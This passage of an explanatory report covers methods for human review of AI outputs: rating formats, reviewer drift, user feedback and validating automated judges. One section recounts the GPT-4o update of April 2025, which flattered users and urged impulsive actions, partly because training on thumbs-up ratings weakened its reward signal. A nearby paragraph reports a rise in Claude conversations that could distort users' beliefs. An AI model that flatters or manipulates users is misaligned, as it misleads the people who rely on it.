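| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Marked errors per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |

(These times are longer than the medians in the previous table, so only the comparison between the two columns is useful.)

The time per error fell by more than half mainly because the model supplied many of the error marks, an average of 1.51 per passage. A team that only needs scores saves six seconds per passage, or about 10%. The benefit is larger for a team that wants detailed lists of errors, provided the extra marks are correct.

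The main risk is that reviewers defer to the model. The translators didn't accept all of the model's suggestions, and they edited as many marks at the end of the job as at the beginning. The researchers also planted errors and kept the tool from marking them. Translators who used the tool marked 71% of these errors, while those without it marked 56%. But the translators with the tool were less likely to score the damaged version below the original, doing so in 76% of cases instead of 86%. After a passage with a planted error, the share of the model's suggestions they accepted fell from 84% to 73%, which suggests that they noticed its mistakes.

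These checks test whether reviewers catch errors the model misses, but not whether they accept its false alarms, which is the more likely problem with a tool that marks too much. The lower average scores could mean the tool helped people find real errors or made good translations look worse.

When the tool found no errors in a passage, the translators usually added none. The researchers infer from this that the tool misses little, and estimate that skipping such passages could save up to 24% of the budget. But reviewers who defer to the tool would also add none, even where it had missed errors. A team that wants to skip outputs the tool leaves unmarked should first have people review some of them without seeing the tool's results.

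### Clearer instructions and three outputs at once

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026) revises the method with clearer guidelines, a more detailed tutorial and a scale with descriptions, on which reviewers choose scores in steps of 5. For example, a score from 45 to 60 means that a translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision before use.

The researchers first tested these changes on English-to-Japanese translations, showing professional translators one translation at a time. The average difference between two reviewers' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. The time per passage rose from 151 seconds to 167, and the number of errors marked per passage rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The scale, guidelines and tutorial all changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

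A larger experiment, with ten translations of each text, varied how many appeared side by side. Reviewers still gave each translation its own score:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Difference between two reviewers' scores | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | **53.7** | **17.0** | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

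(Different reviewers and a different selection of translations explain why these times are so much shorter than those in the first test.)

Showing reviewers three translations at once worked best. They spent 31% less time per passage and disagreed least. They read the source text once for all three, and an error they find in one translation can alert them to the same error in another. But they also marked about a fifth fewer errors than when they saw one translation at a time, so the time per marked error fell by only 13%, and some of the time saved may come from less thorough marking.

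Showing outputs together can also distort their scores, since a mediocre translation may look worse beside an excellent one. The researchers found such an effect, but it averaged only about half a point out of 100. They chose the neighbouring translations at random, so the effect shouldn't consistently favour any system.

The shop could use the same layout to compare three versions of its assistant. A reviewer would read the customer's question and the refund policy once, mark the errors in all three replies, and score each reply.

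### Does giving a reason improve the verdict?

The excerpt experiment is the best evidence that asking for a reason can improve verdicts, since accuracy rose even though the researchers ignored the excerpts. Having to quote a page may make people read it more carefully, and may discourage workers from clicking at random to earn money faster. The shop's head of customer service doesn't click at random, so asking for reasons would probably improve that person's verdicts less.

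Even among paid workers, asking for a reason doesn't always improve the verdict. Kutlu and colleagues describe a study by Chang and others in which people labelled images and wrote justifications where they disagreed. Asking for the justifications didn't by itself make the labels more accurate.

A reviewer can also write a reason to defend a verdict they have already reached. Someone who likes the tone of the headphones reply might pass it, write "clear and friendly", and never check the deadline. Writing the reason wouldn't have improved that verdict, but it would help a colleague see that the reviewer may not have opened the policy.

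The order of verdict and reason could affect how often this happens. In Husain's procedure, the expert decides whether the output passes and then explains why, while ESA reviewers mark errors before they choose a score. Kocmi and colleagues expect marking to make the score more accurate, because the reviewer has already looked for errors and can see them on the screen. Marking errors first could also make reviewers harsher, or lead them to give too much weight to faults they can highlight, such as a wrong number, and too little to faults such as evasiveness, which may not appear in any single phrase.

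None of these studies had people judge the same outputs in both orders, so they can't show how much the order matters. The closest comparison is with language models. Zhang and colleagues wrote one set of rating instructions from reasoning that models produced before giving a score, and another from explanations that a model wrote after seeing the human score. The first set produced better agreement with people on how engaging stories were (tau of 0.38 versus 0.33). The two sets were nearly equal on the correctness of chatbot replies and the consistency of news summaries.

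The shop could test whether the order matters for its own reviewers by planting wrong policy facts in some replies. Half the reviewers would label each reply before writing the reason, and the other half would write the reason first. If reviewers who label first catch 80% of the planted errors, the shop would need about 200 judgments of planted errors in each order to detect a rise to 90% among those who write the reason first. It should also include replies without errors, in case writing the reason first makes reviewers fail more good replies too.

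Without such a test, the choice can depend on what the reviewer is judging. For a refund deadline, it makes sense to find the relevant sentence in the policy before choosing pass or fail, because a first impression is of little use. For tone, the first impression may be what the shop wants to measure, since customers react to a reply without marking its errors first.

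## Following quality over time and explaining a change

The shop can have reviewers give either the verdict or the reasons first, but it should keep to one order. If reviewers switched halfway through the year, their verdicts might change, and the pass rate would move even though the assistant had stayed the same. Results over time show how quality changed only if reviewers saw the same kinds of outputs, answered the same question and applied the same standard throughout.

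### What has to stay the same

A change in the mix of outputs can by itself change the pass rate. Suppose the assistant passes on 90% of simple questions and 60% of hard ones. If simple questions make up 80% of the sample in March and 60% in June, the overall pass rate falls from 84% to 78%, although the assistant handles both kinds as well as before. The shop can report the two kinds separately, or weight June's results to match March's mix, which gives 84% again.

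In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar warn that scores may also stop being comparable with older ones when a team changes its test set. They accept this because tests should change as the product does, and they suggest tracking long-term progress with business measures such as how many customers leave. The shop could also keep a fixed core of checks, such as the five refund facts, and report those as one series. Any check it adds later would start its own series.

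The standard in reviewers' heads is harder to hold constant because the data don't record it. Suppose the shop's reviewers become stricter by 0.2 standard deviations of perceived quality. At an 80% pass rate, that moves the threshold from 0.84 to 0.64 standard deviations below the mean, so the pass rate falls to about 74% with no change in the product. This shift is as large as the improvement from 80% to 85% in the earlier example and would hide it. A 95% pass rate would fall only to 93%, but the number of failures would rise by almost half.

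Graded scores drift in the same way. If five well-spread scores average 3.0, the same change in strictness lowers the average to about 2.8.

Reviewers' comments change with what they have recently noticed. Suppose one reply in ten contains a broken link, but reviewers click only a fifth of the links. They will write about two comments on broken links per 100 replies. If a colleague then mentions the problem and they start clicking four fifths of the links, they will write about eight, so the failure rate seems to have quadrupled even though it hasn't changed. Reviewers' criteria also change as they read, so a new theme in the comments may describe a problem that was already there.

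### When a new reviewer joins

A company whose AI agent interviews job candidates by video nearly missed a real improvement because of a change in its reviewers. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 of its interviews from March to August 2026. Reviewers checked a list of items in nine areas, such as latency (the agent's response time), and an index averaged the share of items passed in each area.

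One reviewer worked on every batch of interviews. Another joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on, giving scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, but the rise was 0.48 after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had done the scoring. Part of that could still come from the candidates, because the company was recruiting through different channels by the summer and the recordings didn't show which channel each candidate had come through.

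The two reviewers differed even on pass/fail items. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations for latency, where reviewers have to judge how long a pause is too long, but close to zero for video freezes, which a reviewer either sees or doesn't. The stricter reviewer flagged critical failures, a short list of faults such as a dropped session, 2.2 percentage points less often than the other reviewer in the same batches. Subtracting a single figure for strictness would therefore have corrected some series and distorted others.

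Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches. These overlaps reveal differences between reviewers but not a change they share. If both reviewers had grown more lenient over the summer, the adjusted index would have risen even if the agent hadn't improved.

### How far the same reviewers drift

Studies disagree about how much people's standards move. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) followed essay markers over five successive periods and found that the markers' strictness drifted towards the average. Better outputs may also make reviewers harsher. *Marking consistency over time*, from the exam board AQA, describes research in which markers judged weaker work more harshly after seeing good work. An ordinary refund reply that passed in January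 might fail in June because the replies around it have improved.

Other studies found almost no drift. In *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations* (2019), two groups of ten people rated the same 509 captions four weeks apart, and the average difference was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that drift affected students' results by less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

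These results conflict less than they seem to, because averaging over many raters cancels much of the individual drift, and large testing programmes train and monitor their markers. A team with two reviewers may have neither protection. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, one annotator labelled 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on a different day.

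The researchers had hidden 80 repeated items to check for drift. That annotator gave 67 of them the same label both times. Two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few to show whether the annotator's standard had changed or the later batch was more annoying. Many datasets don't allow even this check. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more widely used collections of human preferences rarely have the same person rate the same output twice.

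### Judging old outputs again

A reference set is a fixed set of outputs that reviewers judge again at intervals. Because the outputs don't change, a clear shift in the verdicts means that the standard has changed. Suppose the shop keeps 200 replies from January and has its reviewers judge them again in June, along with 200 new ones:

| | Pass rate in January | Pass rate in June |
|---|---|---|
| 200 replies from January | 80% | 74% |
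| 200 replies from June | – | 76% |

By June's standard, the new replies did slightly better than the old ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points worse to 10.5 points better, so the shop can't tell whether quality improved or declined. Without the reference set, it would report a fall from 80% to 76%.

The change in standard is uncertain too. If 18 of the January replies went from pass to fail and 6 went from fail to pass, the pass rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 11.

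School testing has used this method for years. NAEP, the national assessment of US schoolchildren, has current scorers rescore a pool of responses from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old ones. NAEP also uses earlier responses to qualify scorers during training, and keeps notes on how scorers handled new types of response so that later teams can handle them the same way.

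NCES, the US statistics agency that runs NAEP, expects the old and new scores to agree about as often as two scorers originally did. That is close to 100% for a simple two-point maths question, while 60% is acceptable for a complex six-point writing task. The team can miss drift if it checks only the agreement rate. The shop's 24 changed verdicts give 88% agreement, but 12 changes in each direction would give the same rate and would be ordinary noise. The team can tell drift from noise by checking which way the verdicts moved.

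The choice of outputs can also make reviewers' standards appear to drift when they haven't. Suppose the shop builds its set from 100 passes and 100 fails so that failures are well represented. Even if reviewers' standards stay the same, some borderline replies will get a different label when they are reviewed again. If 7.5% of the passes now fail and 30% of the fails now pass, the set's pass rate rises from 50% to 61%, and reviewers seem to have become more lenient. In ordinary traffic with an 80% pass rate, the same rates of change would cancel out.

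Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) analyse this problem in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, for test papers sampled by their old scores. Reweighting corrects the expected result. In the shop's case, counting the former passes as 80% of the set and the former fails as 20% brings the pass rate back to 80%. Donoghue and colleagues caution that the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

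Reviewers should see the old replies mixed with new ones and without dates, because someone who knows a reply is from January may expect it to be worse. This won't always work. If the assistant's greeting changed in April, for example, anyone can tell the two groups apart. Better new replies may also make the old ones look worse, although this effect was small in the translation experiment described earlier.

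Reviewers also need the policy that applied when the assistant wrote the reply. If the shop extends its refund deadline to 30 days in May, reviewers using the new policy would mark the headphones reply from January as correct, even though it was wrong when the assistant wrote it.

Even when the standard stays the same, a chart of pass rates over time needs confidence intervals. If the shop reviews 100 replies a week and the true pass rate stays at 80%, most weekly results will lie between 72% and 88%. Over twelve weeks, there is nearly an even chance that at least one result will fall outside that range. Without intervals, a team may spend time explaining changes that are due only to chance.

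### Finding out what changed

Once the shop is confident that quality has changed, engineers need to know which part of it changed. Husain and Shankar give an example of a dashboard score that rises from 3.2 to 3.7, but the score alone doesn't show this. Suppose it averages four ratings, and tone rises from 3.4 to 4.8 and clarity from 3.2 to 4.2, while accuracy falls from 3.0 to 2.6 and completeness stays at 3.2. The average rises by half a point although the assistant gives customers more wrong information.

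Something similar may have happened at the interviewing company. After a large release in April, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The comparison covers only four batches, and a fault in the recording system may have caused some of the apparent failures. Zhang and Esposito's advice is still sound: "Report families, not indices." (A family is one of the nine areas.)

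An overall pass rate has the same weakness, because one failure can replace another. Suppose the shop reviews 200 replies in March and 200 in June, and each failing reply has one fault:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that pass | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong refund deadline | 24 | 4 |
| Postage question unanswered | 6 | 6 |
| No route to a human | 10 | 30 |

The pass rate is 80% in both months, but the separate checks show that the engineers nearly fixed the deadline problem and that reaching a human became much harder. If several comments on the 30 new failures read "asked for a person, got the return form", the engineers can start by looking at whatever makes the assistant offer the form. They can then change it and rerun the same customer messages to test whether it caused the failures.

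A log of product changes helps narrow the search for a cause, although it may be incomplete. The largest jump in the interviewing agent's index came in late May, about seven weeks after the last recorded release. Zhang and Esposito couldn't tell whether the April release had taken time to show its effects, an unrecorded change had reached the product, or the candidates had changed. The supplier could also have updated the model without changing its name.

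### The case for a single graded series

One overall score per output takes little effort to collect, and it can show a change in quality even when every output passes. Suppose the shop passes every reply that scores 4 or 5. In March, 60% of replies get a 5 and 40% a 4. In June, 20% get a 5 and 80% a 4. The average falls from 4.6 to 4.2, but the pass rate is 100% in both months.

Separate checks can miss such a decline too. At the interviewing company, reviewers also gave each interview an overall impression from 1 to 10. On a test version of the agent, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 while the results in the nine areas barely changed. Almost all of these scores came from one reviewer, so a change of reviewers doesn't explain the fall. A general shift in standards is also unlikely, because impressions of the released version stayed flat over the same weeks.

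The reviewer was evidently reacting to something the list of items didn't cover. A short comment beside each low score might have shown what it was. A team can therefore use one overall score to detect a problem, and checks and comments to find the cause. The overall score needs a reference set more than a check on the refund deadline does, because it depends so heavily on each reviewer's standard.

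### Feedback that users volunteer

Many AI products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and an optional comment box. This feedback takes no reviewer time, but very few users give it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on about 0.6% of turns, and these clicks occurred in about 2% of roughly 6,300 conversations.

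An automated analysis of the developers' messages found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, with about seven negative turns for every positive one. That ratio probably overstates dissatisfaction, because developers have to write again to get a mistake corrected but don't have to write "thanks". The figures come from one workplace, so response rates in consumer products could be quite different.

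Low response rates make trends unreliable because satisfied and dissatisfied people may respond at different rates. Suppose 1% of satisfied customers and 10% of dissatisfied ones click a thumb, and each group clicks the one you would expect:

| 10,000 conversations | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dissatisfied customers | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 500 dissatisfied customers | 95 | 50 | 66% |
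| 1,000 dissatisfied customers, with a more visible thumbs-up button | 180 | 100 | 64% |

In the last row, the new button has doubled the response rate of satisfied customers. This raises the share of thumbs up almost as much as halving the number of dissatisfied customers would.

Optional comments are also selective. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback* recommends opening the comment box after a user clicks thumbs down. Comments collected this way mostly concern faults, and their number depends on how many people click that button.

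The people who respond may also change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They found that the share of conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't establish why, but suggest that better models may have made fewer basic mistakes for users to complain about, so other kinds of conversation made up more of the feedback.

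These potentially harmful conversations also got more thumbs up than average. Users can't object to a problem they haven't noticed. The customer with the headphones might give the assistant a thumbs up for its friendly reply and learn about the 14-day deadline only when the shop refuses the refund.

Users' written feedback can still help engineers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had language models revise faulty answers with and without feedback. On complaints from real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. The researchers used an automated judge to score the fixes, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa of 0.24), so these figures are rough. Simulated feedback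 also helped both models fix answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, where the judge's agreement with the human check was much better (0.81).

The study also shows that an answer can win a comparison despite having a fault that a comment identified. For the damaged answers that the larger model repaired only with feedback, the researchers asked an automated judge to choose between the revisions made with and without feedback. The judge preferred the repaired answer only 55% of the time.

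### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to weigh vague comments against favourable numbers when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new version on its test sets and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Experienced staff also tried it in conversation.

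The test results generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to please users instead of answering honestly. OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches if qualitative signals were poor, even when A/B tests looked good.

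The numbers were consistent with the testers' judgments. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and people often like being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. A model trained partly to get thumbs up may get more of them in a test without being more useful. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

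Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the testers' impressions. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic to the decision. Lambert writes that models often seem odd, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them, and that researchers naturally trust what they can measure.

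A vague comment is a good reason to investigate before launch, even if it isn't enough to reject an update. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the replies that bothered them, used those to write a question such as "does the reply endorse a plan that the user should reconsider?", and applied it to both versions' answers to the same messages. That would have tested the concern directly, which the A/B test couldn't do.

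One case can't show how often such concerns are justified. OpenAI published this account because the launch went badly, and updates that worried testers but turned out well don't get a public post-mortem. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 20 updates and 4 of them turn out to be harmful. Holding back all 20 would prevent 4 bad launches and delay 16 sound ones. The account also omits how many testers were uneasy and exactly what they wrote, and Willison and Lambert both rely on it. A company could learn how much weight its testers' impressions deserve by recording them before every launch and later comparing them with what happened.

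## What reviews cost and how teams divide them among the formats

Collecting testers' written impressions before every launch takes time, as do scores, checks and repeat judgments of old outputs. A team with a fixed number of expert hours must do fewer reviews to get more detail from each. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how long an output takes to read.

### Reading, deciding and recording

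A reviewer reads the output and any material needed to judge it, such as the refund policy, then decides on a verdict and records it by clicking or typing. The format mainly affects the time spent deciding and recording. A narrow check can also shorten the reading, since a reviewer checking only the deadline may need to read just one sentence.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) comes closest to timing reading and recording separately. Paid online participants read an AI assistant's answer of about 200 words on a task such as choosing a smart lock. On a second page, they marked any paragraphs they wanted changed, wrote a request about them, and rated their confidence in the answer. In the group whose assistant asked no questions before answering, reading took 81 seconds on average and the second page took another 81. Those participants accepted 46% of the answers unchanged, so they had no request to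 write for them. The time on the second page probably overstates how long recording took, because the answer stayed on the screen and some participants will have reread it.

Explaining a judgment in full takes much longer than making it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 32 professional annotators who read two AI replies and either chose one or said they were neutral. The median time was 47 to 48 seconds, including the reading. The annotators later watched a replay of their own work and explained their reasoning aloud, which took a median of 210 seconds for judgments of helpfulness and 281 for harmlessness.

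A written comment can be as short as "says 30 days, policy is 14." In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 people judged feedback on stories and added their own comments, which averaged 57 characters. They spent a median of 82 seconds on each example.

The choice of rating scale seems to have little effect on how long reviews take. In *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), crowd workers rated search documents on two numeric scales, and their times of 50 to 100 seconds differed by only about 5 seconds between scales. The number of judgments has a larger effect. In the chatbot study described earlier, marking every message for 16 behaviours took about nine times as long as rating the whole conversation.

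Reading time is hard to predict from length alone. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites one study of search documents in which reading took about 10 seconds for 100 words and 25 seconds for 1,000. It also cites other studies that found no significant link between length and reading time. A reviewer who has to confirm every fact in a refund reply can't stop early, as people looking for a relevant passage can once they find it. For translations, *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.24 between evaluation time and an estimate based on the length of the source text. Translations with poor automatic scores tended to take longer to evaluate (a correlation of 0.33).

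Bad outputs can take longer to rate as well as to read. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters spent more time on low ratings than on high ones. They had to name the problem when they gave a 1 or a 2, but a 3, which didn't require this, also took longer than a 5. A team that times its reviewers on a good batch may therefore underestimate how long a bad batch will take.

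Reviewers also work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), reviewers' median times for comparing two stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the results of one very fast reviewer, a professional reader, because leaving that person out changed the overall win rates by at most 1.9 percentage points. Because speeds vary this much, a team comparing the cost of two formats should have the same people try both.

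### What 20 expert hours buy

The following example is illustrative. The shop has 20 hours of its expert's time, or 72,000 seconds. Deciding and recording together take 10 seconds for a pass/fail label, 20 for a score and 60 for a comment. If reading takes $r$ seconds and deciding and recording take $c$, the budget buys

$$n = \frac{72{,}000}{r + c}$$

reviews.

| What the expert records | Reviews if reading takes 3 minutes | Reviews if reading takes 10 seconds |
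|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail label | 379 | 3,600 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 360 | 2,400 |
| Comment | 300 | about 1,030 |
| Label, plus a comment on the 20% that fail | 356 | 2,250 |

Switching from labels to comments reduces the number of reviews by about a fifth when outputs are long and by more than 70% when they are short, so the format affects cost most for short outputs. Image captions are one example. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), reading and rating a caption took about 10 seconds.

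Commenting only on failures is a good compromise for long outputs. The shop completes 356 reviews instead of 379, and gets explanations for about 71 failures. Passing replies get no comments under this approach, so the expert should still explain a few borderline passes.

Labels cost the least per review, but not always the least per unit of information. If 80% of replies pass, a label keeps 49% of the information about average quality and a 1-to-5 score with well-used grades keeps 92%, assuming equal reviewer noise. For long outputs, the 360 scores give about as much information as 330 exact measurements of perceived quality, and the 379 labels about as much as 190. Scores also give more information for short outputs, equivalent to about 2,200 exact measurements, compared with 1,760 for labels.

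In this example, labels would be the better choice only if reading a reply took less than about 12 seconds at a 50% pass rate, or less than 2 seconds at an 80% pass rate. Saving time is therefore a weak reason to prefer labels for comparing average quality, unless reviewers hesitate much longer over scores than the example assumes.

When outputs are long, the team can save more time by making them easier to read than by choosing a quicker format. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar suggest keeping everything the reviewer needs on one screen, hiding less important details until the reviewer asks for them, and linking extracted facts to their sources. If changes like these cut reading time from three minutes to two, reviewers could write 400 comments in the 20 hours, more than the number of labels they gave in that time before.

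Reviewers can also record more from each reading. If reading an output takes three minutes and each check takes 10 seconds, five checks take 230 seconds with one reading and 950 seconds with a separate reading for each. In the search experiment described earlier, copying an excerpt added only about two seconds for practised workers.

Showing several translations of the same text together also saves reading, though how much depends on the material. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, the time per passage fell from 81 seconds to 43 for news and from 100 to 71 for narrated videos when reviewers saw three translations at once instead of one. For social media posts it stayed at about 55 seconds with three translations but fell with two or four, so the breakdown by material is rather noisy.

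### Costs outside the review

Teams also have to write the scale descriptions, train the reviewers, settle their disagreements and group their comments. Few researchers describe this work or publish what it costs. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in papers on language technology and found that the papers reported whether annotators had any training for only 18.7% of the tasks.

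One of the few available prices comes from a project in which at least two people coded each of 72 tasks in up to 26 categories and then settled their disagreements. The work cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €88 per task. That figure doesn't separate the cost of the coding from the cost of the discussions.

DoorDash, a food delivery company, had contractors grade how well restaurants matched customers' searches. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Miao and Song, 2026) reports that the contractors needed weeks of calibration and revised guidelines to apply the criteria consistently. Each round of reviews then took two to five days.

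Preparation can easily take more time than the few extra seconds per score add up to in total. Suppose the shop needs 6 of its 20 hours to write a five-point scale and train people to use it, but only 2 hours to agree on a pass/fail rule. That leaves time for 252 scores or 341 labels for long replies. Most of the preparation is only needed once, though, so the shop could give nearly 360 scores in the next round.

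The extra work for comments is sorting them after they are written, and it grows with their number. If sorting takes 30 seconds per comment, the original 20 hours cover 267 comments on long replies instead of 300.

Having a second person judge an output doubles the time its review takes. Labeling more outputs once usually gives more stable totals than labeling fewer outputs twice, so the shop could have two people judge only a tenth of its replies. It would then have time to label about 345 different replies and could still see where the reviewers disagree.

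### What happens when reviewers get tired

All of these calculations depend on the last review being as good as the first. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. They worked in seven batches of 500, and their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured by a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance.

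Two of the three students also gave increasingly long runs of identical labels, which could mean they were paying less attention. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But most of that speed-up came early, while agreement was still high, and the students disagreed about as often on tweets they had labelled slowly. Speed is therefore a poor sign of fatigue, since practice also makes people faster.

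Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement depended most on how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day passed. However, the gaps were longest in the later batches, which coincided with university tests and deadlines, so the study can't separate the effect of the delay from those of tiredness, a heavy workload or a gradual change in standards.

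Tired reviewers may also write fewer comments, but a low number of comments doesn't prove that a reviewer is tired. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), one assessor commented on 24% of items and two others on 90% and 100%. The assessor who commented least identified an average of 3.8 problems per comment, compared with 1.3 for each of the others. The three therefore differed much less in the number of problems they identified per item (about 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3) than in how often they commented.

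Mixing old and new versions at random throughout each session keeps one version from getting most of the judgments the expert makes when tired. A team can check whether the expert's attention drops by planting errors in a few replies near the beginning and end of a session. In a study by He and colleagues, annotators could stop after every ten items because explaining their reasoning took so much mental effort.

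### From first comments to automated judges

Teams can usually combine the formats. Many use comments to find out what goes wrong, turn the important problems into checks, and then have a language model apply some of those checks to more outputs than people could read. The sequence below follows Husain and Shankar's advice and lists the most likely failure at each stage.

| Stage | What it provides for the next stage | How it can fail |
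|---|---|---|
| Comments on a small, varied sample | Notes tied to particular outputs | Rare problems don't appear, or the reviewer doesn't notice them |
| Failure list | Named problems with definitions and examples | Broad groups combine problems that need different repairs |
| Checks for important failures | Pass/fail labels from people | Nobody wrote a check for something customers care about |
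| Automated judges | Verdicts on many more outputs, with suspected failures for people to read | The judge repeats mistakes in the labels or raises too many false alarms |
| Fresh comments at intervals | New failures and better definitions | The team skips this stage because its existing checks look good |

Most failures should not reach the fourth stage. If the assistant leaves out the postage because nobody told it to include it, the shop can add that instruction. Ordinary code can detect a link to an error page. Husain and Shankar advise building automated judges only for failures that take judgment to detect and persist after such repairs, because judges need labelled examples and weekly maintenance.

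The first round barely fits into the shop's 20 hours. Comments on 100 long replies take 6.7 hours, and another 150 labels for one failure take 7.9. That leaves about 5 hours to sort comments and discuss difficult cases. The shop can check for two or three failures in the same reading, as long as each is common enough in those replies.

Reviewers then have to keep writing comments. Husain and Shankar suggest aiming for at least 100 new outputs in each review cycle, and looking at 10 to 20 unusual ones each week in between. The cycles they have seen typically last two to four weeks. They report spending 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. For teams that can't spare that much time, they suggest spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. That leaves 36 to 90 seconds per output, which is far too little for the long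 replies in the example.

### Testing a judge against human labels

Before relying on an automated judge, the team needs to know how often the judge catches failures and how often it wrongly flags good outputs. Husain and Shankar suggest that a trusted expert label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. The team can put 10% to 20% of them in the judge's instructions as worked examples, use 40% to 45% to find and correct the judge's mistakes, and save the rest for one final test, so that nobody adjusts the judge to fit the test examples.

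They also recommend having 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails in each of the two larger sets, where possible. That requires at least 120 examples across the two sets, and therefore about 135 in total, so 100 labels aren't enough.

Finding the fails is usually harder than labelling them. Suppose the assistant uses a cheerful tone with an upset customer in 6% of replies. The expert would have to read about 1,000 random replies to find the 60 fails needed for both sets, which would take 53 hours. The shop will have to search for likely fails instead, for example among complaints. Those may be easier for the judge to label correctly than the fails in ordinary conversations, in which case the test will overstate the judge's accuracy.

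A judge that passes the test can save the expert a lot of time. Suppose it catches 90% of these failures and correctly passes 95% of good replies. Among 1,000 replies, it flags 54 of the 60 failures along with 47 good replies. The expert can read those 101 replies in a little over 5 hours, instead of reading all 1,000 in 53.

Using the judge to measure how common the failure is takes more care. The share of flagged replies is 10.1%, although only 6% really fail. The team can correct for the judge's mistakes with a standard formula:

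$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.101 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.06$$

However, the result's accuracy depends on the estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flagged 2 of the 40 good replies in the final test, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 17%. A rate of 10% would explain nearly all of the flags, so the shop couldn't rule out that the problem is extremely rare. With 20 false alarms among 400 good replies, the interval narrows to about 3% to 8%. Husain and Shankar's 30 to 50 passes are enough to identify a bad judge, but far too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

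The expert's reasons are also useful at this stage. In a study by He and colleagues, language models received examples of an annotator's past choices and predicted that person's next ones. Adding the annotator's spoken explanations improved the predictions more than adding records of their mouse movements and clicks, which often made the predictions worse. The best results were up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than those of a judge given no examples. The experiment tested whether a model can imitate one person's preferences, not whether it can find a defined failure, but a team that wants its judge to follow one expert's standard has a similar problem.

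### Three companies' choices

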